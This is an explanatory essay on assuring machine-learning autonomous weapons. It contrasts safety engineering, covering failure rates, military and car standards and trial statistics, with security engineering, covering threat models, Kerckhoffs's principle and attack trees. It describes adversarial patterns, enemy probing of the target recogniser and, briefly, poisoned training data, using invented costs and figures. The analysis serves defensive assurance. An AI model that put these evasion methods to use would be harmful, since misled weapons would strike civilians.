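# Safety engineering and security engineering in assuring weapons against an intelligent enemy

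## Accidental failure, provoked failure and the rules weapons must meet

Engineers have two approaches to keeping machines from doing harm they should not do. Safety engineering deals with faults, errors and natural variation, and aims to keep the harm they cause acceptably rare. Security engineering protects a system from people who try to make it fail and who adapt to its defences. Both can provide assurance, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required. Makers of cars and aircraft rely mostly on safety engineering, while defenders of computer networks rely on security engineering. A weapon needs both because it works in weather and dirt against an enemy who wants it to fail. The need is greatest for autonomous weapons, which choose and strike targets without further human action once a person has switched them on, and above all for those that recognise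 targets by machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples.

Imagine a small attack drone that uses a camera to search a road for armoured troop carriers. One foggy morning, its software misidentifies the blurred outline of a farm truck as a troop carrier, and the drone hits the truck. The next day is clear, but the enemy has worked out which painted pattern causes the same error and has bolted panels with that pattern to another farm truck. The drone hits that truck too. The two wrecks look alike, but the first error was an accident caused by fog, which will return about as often as it always has. The enemy caused the second deliberately, perhaps to use up a drone or to publicise the farmers' deaths, and can repeat it the next day on any road.

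Road-sign detectors can fail by accident or be made to fail. A detector that finds a stop sign in good light may lose it in fog, according to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software built around machine learning. The chapter also reproduces an experiment that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, in which a few small, carefully placed stickers made a detector read a stop sign as a speed limit. Engineers call an input altered on purpose an adversarial example. When used against a weapon, it is one kind of countermeasure, meaning anything an enemy does to make a weapon miss, fail or strike the wrong thing. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the case that worries lawyers most, a school bus altered so that a weapon mistakes it for a military transport.

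### Two traditions that overlap

Safety engineers usually start from the harm and work back. They list the hazards, which are the conditions in which an accident can happen, look for possible causes of each, design something to prevent it or soften its effect, and collect evidence that the design works. They rank hazards by likelihood multiplied by severity, often in grades no finer than "likely" and "very unlikely". For the drone, one hazard would be flying armed over a road that farmers use while unable to tell their trucks from troop carriers. Fog could cause this, and one remedy is a rule that the drone turns back in poor visibility. Such rules together make up the operational design domain, the stated limits of place, weather, targets and speed within which the maker claims that the system works.

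*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) distinguishes security engineering from other engineering by its assumptions. All engineers promise that a system will work if its surroundings meet certain conditions, but in security engineering the surroundings include someone trying to break those conditions. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what that person knows, can do and wants.

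A method that works well against accidental errors can be useless against deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a number computed from the message by a public method, and the receiver computes it again. If noise has garbled the text, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But a forger can change the text and send it with a new checksum. To guard against forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

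Still, the difference is one of emphasis, since safety engineers also think about worst cases constantly. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst the pressure is higher and the explosion worse, so a relief valve may protect people better than a stronger tank. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for distinguishing safety from security in Chinese, which uses one word for both, lists foreseeable misuse among the ordinary concerns of safety. Safety engineers also separate random failures from systematic ones, as the survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) notes. A cracked bolt is a random failure, while a design error is systematic because it produces the same failure whenever its trigger occurs. An enemy looks for triggers that always work.

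Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, group safety analysis with the analysis of adversaries and separate both from risk and reliability analysis, which rest on probabilities. By that classification, much of what is called the "safety" approach to weapons, especially counting failures in trials, is reliability analysis.

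Security engineers do not try to stop everything. The models surveyed in *Building a Cybersecurity Risk Metamodel for Improved Method and Tool Integration* (2024) include the attacker's capability and motive, and let the defender accept or transfer a risk. A bank, for example, may decide not to guard against a foreign army, based on cost and likelihood.

Safety is commonly said to keep a system from harming its surroundings, and security to keep the surroundings from harming the system. Weapons blur this distinction because they exist to harm part of their surroundings, so their safety has to mean not harming the wrong people and things. The truck with the painted panels involves both safety and security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the same sequence in artificial intelligence generally, where an attack defeats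 some property of the system and people outside it are then harmed.

### What a test score covers

To build the drone's target recogniser, developers collect many pictures, and people label each one: troop carrier, farm truck, empty road. A program works through most of the pictures, adjusting its many internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Nobody writes a rule saying that troop carriers have eight wheels. The developers then test the program on the pictures they held back, and the share it gets right is the test score.

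That score is an estimate from a sample. If the test pictures come from dry plains in summer, it predicts performance in those conditions and is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Rare situations barely affect it. If one test picture in a hundred shows fog and the recogniser gets every foggy one wrong, the score drops by only one percentage point. *Safety* therefore recommends separate test sets for such corner cases. The painted panels do not affect the score at all, because the enemy had not made them when the developers took their pictures, and he chose the pattern because it works on this recogniser.

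A harder question for developers is whether a recogniser's answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. A recogniser *f* is robust at a picture *x* if *f(x′) = f(x)* for every picture *x′* within some distance ε of *x*. The developer has to choose how to measure distance, and a measure suited to blur or dim light works poorly for stickers. No useful recogniser can be robust everywhere, because some pictures lie so close to the border between two labels that a small change moves them across it.

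Buchan concludes that officials who must approve such a weapon may see it separate combatants from civilians very well in trials. Without a technical explanation of how it does so, however, the result may owe more to luck than to judgement.

### Two failure rates

Two quantities keep these matters apart. Take a list of situations *c* in which the weapon may find itself, let *f(c)* be the share of uses that fail in situation *c*, and let *p(c)* be how often that situation arises. The expected conditions are the situations for which the makers designed and tested the weapon, together with those frequencies. Then:

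- average failure rate = the sum, over the expected conditions, of *p(c) × f(c)*
- worst-case failure rate = the largest *f(c)* among the situations that an opponent can bring about

The second line omits the frequencies *p(c)* because an opponent can create a situation instead of waiting for it to arise. For example, smoke from a burning barn and smoke from an enemy generator may look identical to the camera, and the recogniser fails equally often with both. But barns burn rarely and at random, while the enemy lays smoke when the drone is overhead. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls the trigger.

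The next table applies the definitions to the drone. The figures are invented for the purpose of illustration and describe no real weapon.

| Situation | Share of expected uses | Uses that fail in any way | Uses that strike civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Haze | 9% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fog | 1% | 40% | 2% |
| Enemy puts a dummy troop carrier in an empty field | none | 90% | 0% |
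| Enemy fixes painted panels to a civilian truck | none | 60% | 60% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **1.75%** | **about 0.16%** |
| **Worst-case failure rate** | | **90%** | **60%** |

A buyer who saw only the averages would think this a good weapon, and it might be one over an undefended road. Neither row of totals forecasts what will happen in a war. The average is right only if the frequencies are, and it gives the enemy's tricks a weight of zero. The worst case is meaningless if the list of things the enemy can do is careless. If the list includes parking every troop carrier under a concrete roof, for example, any camera-guided drone fails every time. The real share of failures would lie somewhere between the two and depend on how often the enemy uses these tricks, which may not be possible to estimate.

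### Wasted shots and civilian harm

The difference between the last two columns of the table matters as much as the difference between chance and intent. A drone that hits a dummy in an empty field is wasted, while one that hits a farm truck kills a farmer, yet an engineer counting failures would record one failure in each case.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, doesn't stop armies from buying bad missiles and wasting them, but it does protect civilians and their property, the wounded and those who surrender. The rate in the last column therefore matters most in law, and the trick that makes it highest may not be the one that causes the most failures overall. In the table, the dummy gives the highest failure rate, but no civilian is near it. An enemy with something to hide will mostly choose the dummy. The panelled truck is a rarer and nastier choice, and a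 test programme aimed only at keeping the weapon effective could miss it.

Measuring failures instead of losses can reverse a design decision, as Eisenberg and Alderson show with a small power grid. The grid has a 10% chance of a moderate blackout that loses 15 megawatt-hours and a 1% chance of a severe one that loses 1,000. Preventing the moderate blackout cuts the chance of failure from 11% to 1%, but the expected loss falls only from 11.5 megawatt-hours to 10. Preventing the severe one cuts the expected loss to 1.5 megawatt-hours but leaves the chance of failure at 10%. An engineer told to reduce failures would therefore prevent the moderate blackout, while one told to reduce losses would prevent the severe one. For the drone, the first engineer would work on dummies and the second on farm trucks.

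A wasted shot can still harm civilians. A missed shot may hit them, and the enemy can put a dummy next to a house, where a drone that strikes it may kill the family inside. Even harmless waste has some legal relevance, because the law lets an attacker weigh the military gain he anticipates against the civilian harm he expects, and he can expect little gain from a weapon that mostly hits dummies.

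### What Additional Protocol I requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties to it, but the United States and Israel are not. Both still review new weapons, the United States as a matter of policy.

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The article does not specify how a state should carry it out, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observed in its 2006 guide to such reviews. A reviewer can reject the weapon or attach conditions, for instance that troops use it only in stable and predictable surroundings. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries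 known to hold reviews.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and it names three kinds:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective"
- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires

Customary law bans indiscriminate weapons, even for states that have not signed the relevant treaty. A weapon is indiscriminate if it cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as international humanitarian law requires.

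Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and must not attack if they expect harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. For the drone, a ministry applies Article 36 years before launch, but the officer who launches it has to apply Article 57 without knowing which truck will be on the road.

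The words "predictability" and "reliability" dominate the debate over autonomous weapons but appear in none of these provisions. Reliability is how consistently a weapon does what its makers designed it to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its users can anticipate what it will do and with what effects. A system can be reliable without being very predictable. A recogniser that scores 99% on its test pictures, for example, is reliable on pictures of that kind, but it is not very predictable if nobody can describe in advance the 1% it gets wrong.

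Lawyers infer both qualities from the articles, reasoning that no one can aim a weapon or limit its effects without some idea of what it will do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, treats reliability, accuracy and predictability as critical to complying with the ban on indiscriminate weapons. It likens using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to firing blind. The closest terms in the Protocol itself are "expected" and "anticipated", which refer to what the attacker foresees. Lawyers disagree on whether that includes a truck with painted panels.

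## The case for certifying weapons as cars and aircraft are certified

Engineers who certify cars and airliners have long experience in stating what to expect from dangerous machines. An airliner's makers redesign it until the remaining risk of a crash is small, though not zero, and give the evidence to officials who can refuse to certify it. Supporters of this approach would do the same for weapons. If testers have measured how often a drone hits the wrong truck under stated conditions, a commander can anticipate its effects and limit them by keeping to those conditions.

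### From a list of hazards to a signature

The US armed forces already assess their weapons this way, using the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). In its eight-step process, the people running a weapons programme write down their approach, list the hazards, assess the risk of each, identify ways to reduce it, apply them, check that they work, get the remaining risk formally accepted, and watch for new hazards until the weapon leaves service. They aim to prevent "mishaps", which are events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage.

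For the drone, the main hazard is still that it flies armed over a road used by farmers and cannot always tell their trucks from troop carriers. Engineers grade the hazard's severity, then its probability, and read the risk level from a matrix. The highest of the four severity grades, "catastrophic", covers any hazard that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The table below shows the part of the matrix for hazards that could kill, with the standard's example figures for each probability grade.

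| Probability grade | Chance of a mishap | Risk level if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

In the invented figures used earlier, the drone strikes civilians in about 0.16% of uses, or 1 in 650, so the risk is High. If its makers program it to turn back in haze as well as fog, it attacks only in clear air, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. That is still just inside the "occasional" band, so the risk stays High. If the drone also sends a picture to an operator before each strike, and operators catch nine mistakes in ten, the rate drops to 1 in 10,000 and the risk to Serious. Reaching Medium would take a further hundredfold improvement, and a hazard that can kill never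 rates as Low unless the designers eliminate it.

The Department of Defense lets engineers measure a rate per firing, per flight hour or per year of service, provided they document the choice. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per flight, an army that flies the drone 10,000 times should expect to hit about one farm truck.

The preferred remedy is a design that removes the hazard. The next best are, in order, a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, an added safety device, a warning, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone where someone could die. A rule in the manual against launching in fog belongs to that group. A sensor that measures visibility and turns the drone back ranks higher because it is a safety device.

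Someone must then accept the remaining risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium risk, a more senior executive must accept a Serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a High one. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree to Serious and High risks. If accidents later show that the risk was higher than thought, someone must accept it again.

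Engineers grade software differently, by the severity of the harm and by how much control the software has, because the Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. The top control category, "autonomous", covers software that controls dangerous hardware with no planned way for anyone or anything to prevent the mishap. If such software could kill, the programme has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. A programme that skips part of this work must record the risk as High. The drone's recogniser would fall into the top category if nobody could stop a strike. Giving an operator time to veto would lower the category by one, but the required work would stay the same.

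### Cars, blind spots and the operational design domain

Carmakers use two standards that divide the problem differently. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each dangerous event for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, meaning how common the driving situation is (1 to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The sum of the grades determines the integrity level, with 10 giving D (the strictest), 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. Total brake failure at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3, which puts it at level D.

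Each higher level requires stricter design and testing methods. At level D, the standard also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard for military systems because MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk.

A recogniser that misidentifies a truck in fog has no fault in this sense, since every part works as intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures, where a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. Developers classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They reduce the risk in the hazardous situations they know, and search for others through analysis, simulation and road driving until they can argue that the undiscovered ones pose an acceptably small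 risk. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves deliberate attacks to separate cybersecurity standards.

The operational design domain sets the boundaries of that search. Engineers look for hazards inside it, draw their test situations from it and make no claim about anything outside it. In December 2021, for example, German regulators approved a Mercedes system that drives the car by itself, but only on suitable stretches of motorway and at no more than 60 kilometres per hour. When conditions go beyond the domain's limits, the machine has to hand control back or reach a safe state, which for the drone means turning round.

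Narrowing the domain is often the cheapest way to make a machine safer, but it makes the machine less useful. The drone that attacks only in clear air loses a tenth of its expected uses. It also has to detect when it has left its domain, and a drone that can't measure visibility would fly on into the fog.

Developers put all this together in a safety case, a structured argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for military equipment. The top claim for the drone might be that, within its domain, it strikes a civilian vehicle in no more than 1 use in 10,000. That would rest on the claims that the drone picks a civilian vehicle in at most 1 clear-air use in 1,000, that the visibility sensor works, and that operators catch nine errors in ten. Trials could support the first claim, laboratory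 tests the second, and exercises with real crews the third. This approach suits machine learning because it doesn't need a perfect recogniser. *Safety* advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build a safe system around it.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses therefore has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A worse weapon would have a smaller chance, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the weapon fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

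A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same claim to about 4,750. If the engineers respond by changing the software, then strictly speaking the earlier trials tested different software, and the count should start again. At $100,000 a missile, 3,000 live shots would cost $300 million, so a programme on a normal budget would have to rely largely on simulation and flights without a warhead.

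The same arithmetic gives much stricter requirements for cars and aircraft. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers. Airliners have to meet a stricter figure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal is less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million flight hours, so if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill those on board, each may occur no more than once in a billion hours. Regulators call such a failure "extremely improbable", which the aviation training company Sassofia (2024) explains as not expected to happen in the whole working life of all aeroplanes of one type.

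As a rule of thumb, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours on average takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rejected the obvious ways to avoid such long testing. They showed that fitting a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolating from it, still takes far too much testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But someone has to show that the failures are independent, and observing such rare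 joint failures takes as long as testing one very reliable program.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The drone's safety case also assumes independence when it multiplies the recogniser's error rate by the operator's, but a blurred picture that misleads one may well mislead the other.

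Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar conclusion. If a tester initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *x* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *x*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and nobody can justify confidence in a billion this way without already having strong grounds for it.

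Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of software reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, still highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

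These results are less of a problem for weapons makers than for aircraft makers. A failure rate of one in 1,000 uses would be disastrous for an airliner, but a drone that struck civilians that rarely might be better than the weapon it replaces, and 3,000 trials can test whether it meets that rate. Only "improbable", the rarest probability grade in the military matrix, cannot practically be tested, since it would require about three million clean trials.

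### What aviation does instead

Aircraft makers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of individual parts. They can measure how often a pump or a sensor fails, and if two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours for unrelated reasons, they can work out how rarely both will fail together. They also rely on fail-safe design, which *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, described. Designers assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and arrange the aircraft so that it can still fly and land. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, lists duplicate engines, hydraulics and flight controls among the means of doing this.

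For software, aviation largely replaces the numerical target with rules for how developers work. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the rules get stricter as the worst consequence of a failure gets more serious. At the top level, developers must trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test each condition that can affect a decision. On a page for NASA, Butler goes further, arguing that because nobody can measure reliability this high, developers must use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

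The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, also exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the usual probability calculation, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out the odds. Manufacturers instead have to build in particular features or pass specific reliability tests. This precedent helps the case for certifying weapons, because a safety board could still require a feature, such as an operator's power to abort after launch, even if nobody can estimate the probability of an enemy's actions.

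### Learned software in aircraft and cars

Aviation certification relies on tracing code to requirements, which does not work well for machine learning. Developers can trace the code of a recogniser to a requirement, but the recogniser tells a troop carrier from a farm truck using numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for those. The US military standard has the same problem, because much of the extra work it requires for autonomous software is examining design and code.

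Standards bodies are trying to regulate the data and training behind machine-learning components as strictly as aviation regulates code. SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a process for certifying these components. Its drafts, ARP6983 and ED-324, cover models whose training ends before they enter service.

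The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes software that assists a person, works in a team with a person, or acts largely on its own. Its 2024 guidance and the detailed rules it proposed for consultation in November 2025 cover the first two. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two car standards to machine learning. It is a provisional specification, which ISO uses when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready.

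Supporters can fairly say that regulators have found a workable way to approve machine-learned software. But EASA has started with software that works alongside a person. A drone that chooses and strikes its own targets would fall into a category that EASA has left for later.

McDermid writes in *Safety, Security and Autonomy* that he originally thought autonomy changed nothing essential, because hazards, threats and vulnerabilities remain the same and engineers can apply the established analyses. He still recommends those analyses as the first step, but he increasingly believes that autonomous systems are different. One reason concerns redundancy. Aircraft makers install a second system of a different kind in case the first fails, but it is unclear whether anyone can train two recognisers that are different enough to make different mistakes. Another is that developers often add artificial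 examples to training data to cover rare events, and badly chosen or planted examples could teach the system to behave dangerously.

### Why supporters think this suits weapons

All weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing. Bombs miss, shells fail to explode until a child picks them up, and frightened soldiers shoot at the wrong car. An army that refuses a drone because it sometimes errs will use something else that also errs, so it is more useful to compare the drone with its alternative, and failure rates make that possible.

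An unguided rocket might kill a civilian in only 1 launch out of 2,000, about a third of the drone's rate. But if it takes forty rockets to destroy one troop carrier, the chance of a civilian death for each carrier destroyed is about 2%. For the drone, which usually needs one launch, the chance is about 0.16%. On these invented numbers, an army that chose the rocket for its lower failure rate per shot would kill more than twelve times as many civilians for the same military result. A reviewer without such numbers could easily choose the wrong weapon.

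Military safety boards also work this way already, so states would not have to create a new institution. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), written while Hall was an analyst on the US Joint Staff, describes the American system. Any munition that a service could use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, which should establish the weapon's basic safety before full engineering development begins. The programme sets measurable thresholds, and failing one can lead the Pentagon to re-examine the programme or change what it builds. Hall thinks this system would suit autonomous weapons with minor changes.

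His list of mandatory measures for them is less reassuring. It covers the protection of friendly personnel, the survival of the system and its compatibility with military networks, but includes no measure of strikes on civilians in enemy territory.

The Pentagon has since amended its standard, MIL-STD-882E, to cover civilian casualties and damage to civilian property. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the change, issued in September 2023, which was meant to make safety reviews consider features such as a planned way to abort after launch, a means of making a weapon harmless and an adjustable explosive yield. The working group also looked for a civilian standard that could replace the military one. It identified 31 candidates, judged only one worth a full evaluation and rejected that one too, partly because it lacked a mandatory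 risk matrix and a clear rule on who accepts risk.

Practice is still changing. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, described how the US Army's aviation and missile safety office has worked to adapt its risk assessment to software that uses AI, while the Army wants new equipment quickly and has limited resources. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems from February 2025. It also records that in January 2026 a new process replaced the one the services had used to set the requirements Hall describes.

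### The assumption under the numbers

All these figures hold only if future uses resemble the tests. Each trial is a draw from a mix of situations *c*, which arise with frequencies *p(c)*. Three thousand trials without a failure put an upper limit on the average failure rate for that mix but reveal much less about any single situation in it.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a drone's expected uses involves a farm truck carrying pipes that look like a gun barrel. The chance that this never comes up in 3,000 trials is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%, so a drone that strikes such a truck every time could still finish testing without a bad result. As long as such trucks stay rare, these strikes barely change the average failure rate, and the certificate remains correct.

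The condition usually holds well enough on civilian roads, and engineers can collect new data and retest when they find that conditions have changed. But an enemy who learns about the pipes can put them on as many trucks as he likes. Hall concedes that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts, and he recommends more simulation, experiments and testing.

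The last step of the military standard is a partial remedy. It requires programmes to keep looking for new hazards after a weapon enters service and to have someone accept any newly discovered risk. This works best when the first sign of a new hazard does little harm. If the enemy puts dummies in empty fields, the army loses some drones and updates its list of hazards. But if the enemy disguises civilian trucks, the programme office may first learn of it from reports of dead farmers.

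## The case for assuming an enemy who searches for the weakness

Security engineers would say that the programme office should have looked for the disguised truck before the drone entered service. They assume that someone is searching for a situation in which the system fails, and that he will recreate it as often as he can once he finds it. In their view, trials without such a person cannot show how a weapon will perform in a war, however many the testers run.

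### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) illustrates this idea by contrasting two computers. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, fails by chance, while an opponent controls Satan's computer and makes its answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

Their examples are cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that can, for instance, let two computers confirm each other's identity. Flaws in these protocols can go unnoticed for years, even though most have only two to five messages and a competent designer might expect to get them right. Needham himself published one with Michael Schroeder in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found an attack on it seventeen years later. The attack resembles a trick that lets a beginner hold his own against a grandmaster at postal chess.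 The beginner plays two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and copies each one's moves to the other. In the attack, Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who relays messages between her and Bob until Bob believes that Charlie is Alice.

The flaw in that protocol appears only when one of the users cheats, so the failure rate measured over millions of honest runs would have been zero. A designer who assumed that every registered user was honest would also have missed the flaw.

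Anderson and Needham also drew on surveys of how banking systems and electricity meters had failed. Thieves rarely attacked the encryption and mostly exploited blunders in design and management. The designers of one prepaid meter protected the amount of credit on a customer's token but not the price per unit, so a token with the unit price set to a fraction of a cent kept a meter running almost for ever. A drone maker could make the same mistake by encrypting the radio link carefully but giving little thought to what people can put in front of the camera.

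### What the enemy already knows

A threat model begins with what the opponent knows, and the classic advice is to assume that he knows the design. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second is that the system must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carry the code books, an army may lose one in any engagement. He recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida and Mequinenza. Kerckhoffs wanted security to depend only on the key, a short secret that the correspondents can memorise and change.

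Drones are easier to capture than code books because the army flies them towards the enemy. Some crash or fail to explode, and an enemy who recovers one in good condition may be able to copy the recogniser out of it. A recogniser also has no equivalent of a key that the army could change after a capture. Every drone of the type carries the same numbers from training, so a pattern that deceives the captured one will usually deceive the rest. To fix this, the army has to retrain the software and load it onto every drone in the field. Kerckhoffs doubted that an army could count on changing even its keys at will during a long campaign.

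The enemy may not need to capture a weapon to find its weakness. One of Anderson and Needham's rules is that designers should not let an opponent use them as an oracle, meaning a system that gives him information when he queries it. Each drone strike reveals something about how the drone selects targets. The enemy can leave different trucks along a road and see which ones it attacks.

An army can still keep its recogniser secret, which slows the enemy down. Kerckhoffs's principle only requires that the design hold up when the enemy learns the secret.

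The rest of the threat model covers what the enemy can do and what he wants. For the drone, it might state that he has a working copy of the recogniser, can paint, cover or move any vehicle on his side of the front, and can lay smoke over a few roads at a time, but cannot alter the software at the factory. He wants to save his troop carriers, use up the supply of drones and occasionally get the drones to kill farmers so that he can show the deaths on television.

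### One scene in 2,000

Suppose the drone makes only one kind of error. Whenever it sees a flatbed truck with a green tarpaulin roped over the load, it mistakes the truck for a troop carrier and strikes it. On the roads where the army plans to use the drone, such a truck turns up naturally once in 2,000 uses.

The testers draw their trials from the same roads, so the chance that they see no failure in 3,000 trials is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. By the usual arithmetic of reliability testing, they could then claim with 95% confidence that the drone fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The claim would be true, because the actual failure rate is 0.05%, or once in 2,000 uses.

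Then the enemy notices the pattern and gives away green tarpaulins at a market, until a covered truck turns up in 30% of engagements. The failure rate becomes:

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.30

That is 600 times the old rate. In 1,000 launches the army should expect to hit about 300 farm trucks, although the trials had led it to expect at most one. The drone has not changed, and the certificate is still true of the conditions that the testers sampled. Even if the enemy adds a covered truck to only one engagement in 2,000, the failure rate reaches the certified limit.

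Running more trials of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. The testers would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance of encountering the tarpaulin at least once, and about 60,000 for a scene ten times rarer. A tester who thinks of trying a covered truck needs only one trial.

Searching can also be quick. If covered trucks are as rare in a collection of road pictures as they are on the road, an enemy running a captured recogniser on 30 pictures a second would see it make the mistake about once a minute. The army's engineers could run the same search months earlier, and security engineers think they should be required to.

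Real blind spots are seldom this complete. If the drone struck covered trucks only half the time, the same campaign with the tarpaulins would give a failure rate of about 15%, and the enemy would take longer to notice the pattern. A smaller weakness does less damage, but one that goes unnoticed in 3,000 trials can still largely determine the results in the field.

### The cheapest way in

Engineers can search for weaknesses systematically by drawing an attack tree, a method the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described in *Attack Trees* (1999). The opponent's goal stands at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. If any one of several ways is enough, reaching the goal costs as much as the cheapest of them. If the opponent has to complete several steps, it costs the sum of their costs.

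In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the price of getting in rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead.

The same exercise for the drone might look like this, with invented prices. The enemy's goal is to make it hit a farm truck.

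| Method | Steps the enemy has to complete | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covered truck | Watch which trucks the drones strike ($3,000), hand out tarpaulins ($2,000) | $5,000 |
| Painted panels | Recover a crashed drone ($2,000), compute a pattern from its recogniser ($60,000), fit panels ($500) | $62,500 |
| Corrupt operator | Bribe someone who flies the drones ($200,000) | $200,000 |
| False order | Capture a radio ($10,000), break its encryption ($5 million) | $5.01 million |

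The attacker can achieve the goal for $5,000. Retraining the recogniser on pictures of covered trucks would raise that cost to $62,500, but doubling the strength of the encryption would not change it. Schneier compares such misplaced effort to driving one enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

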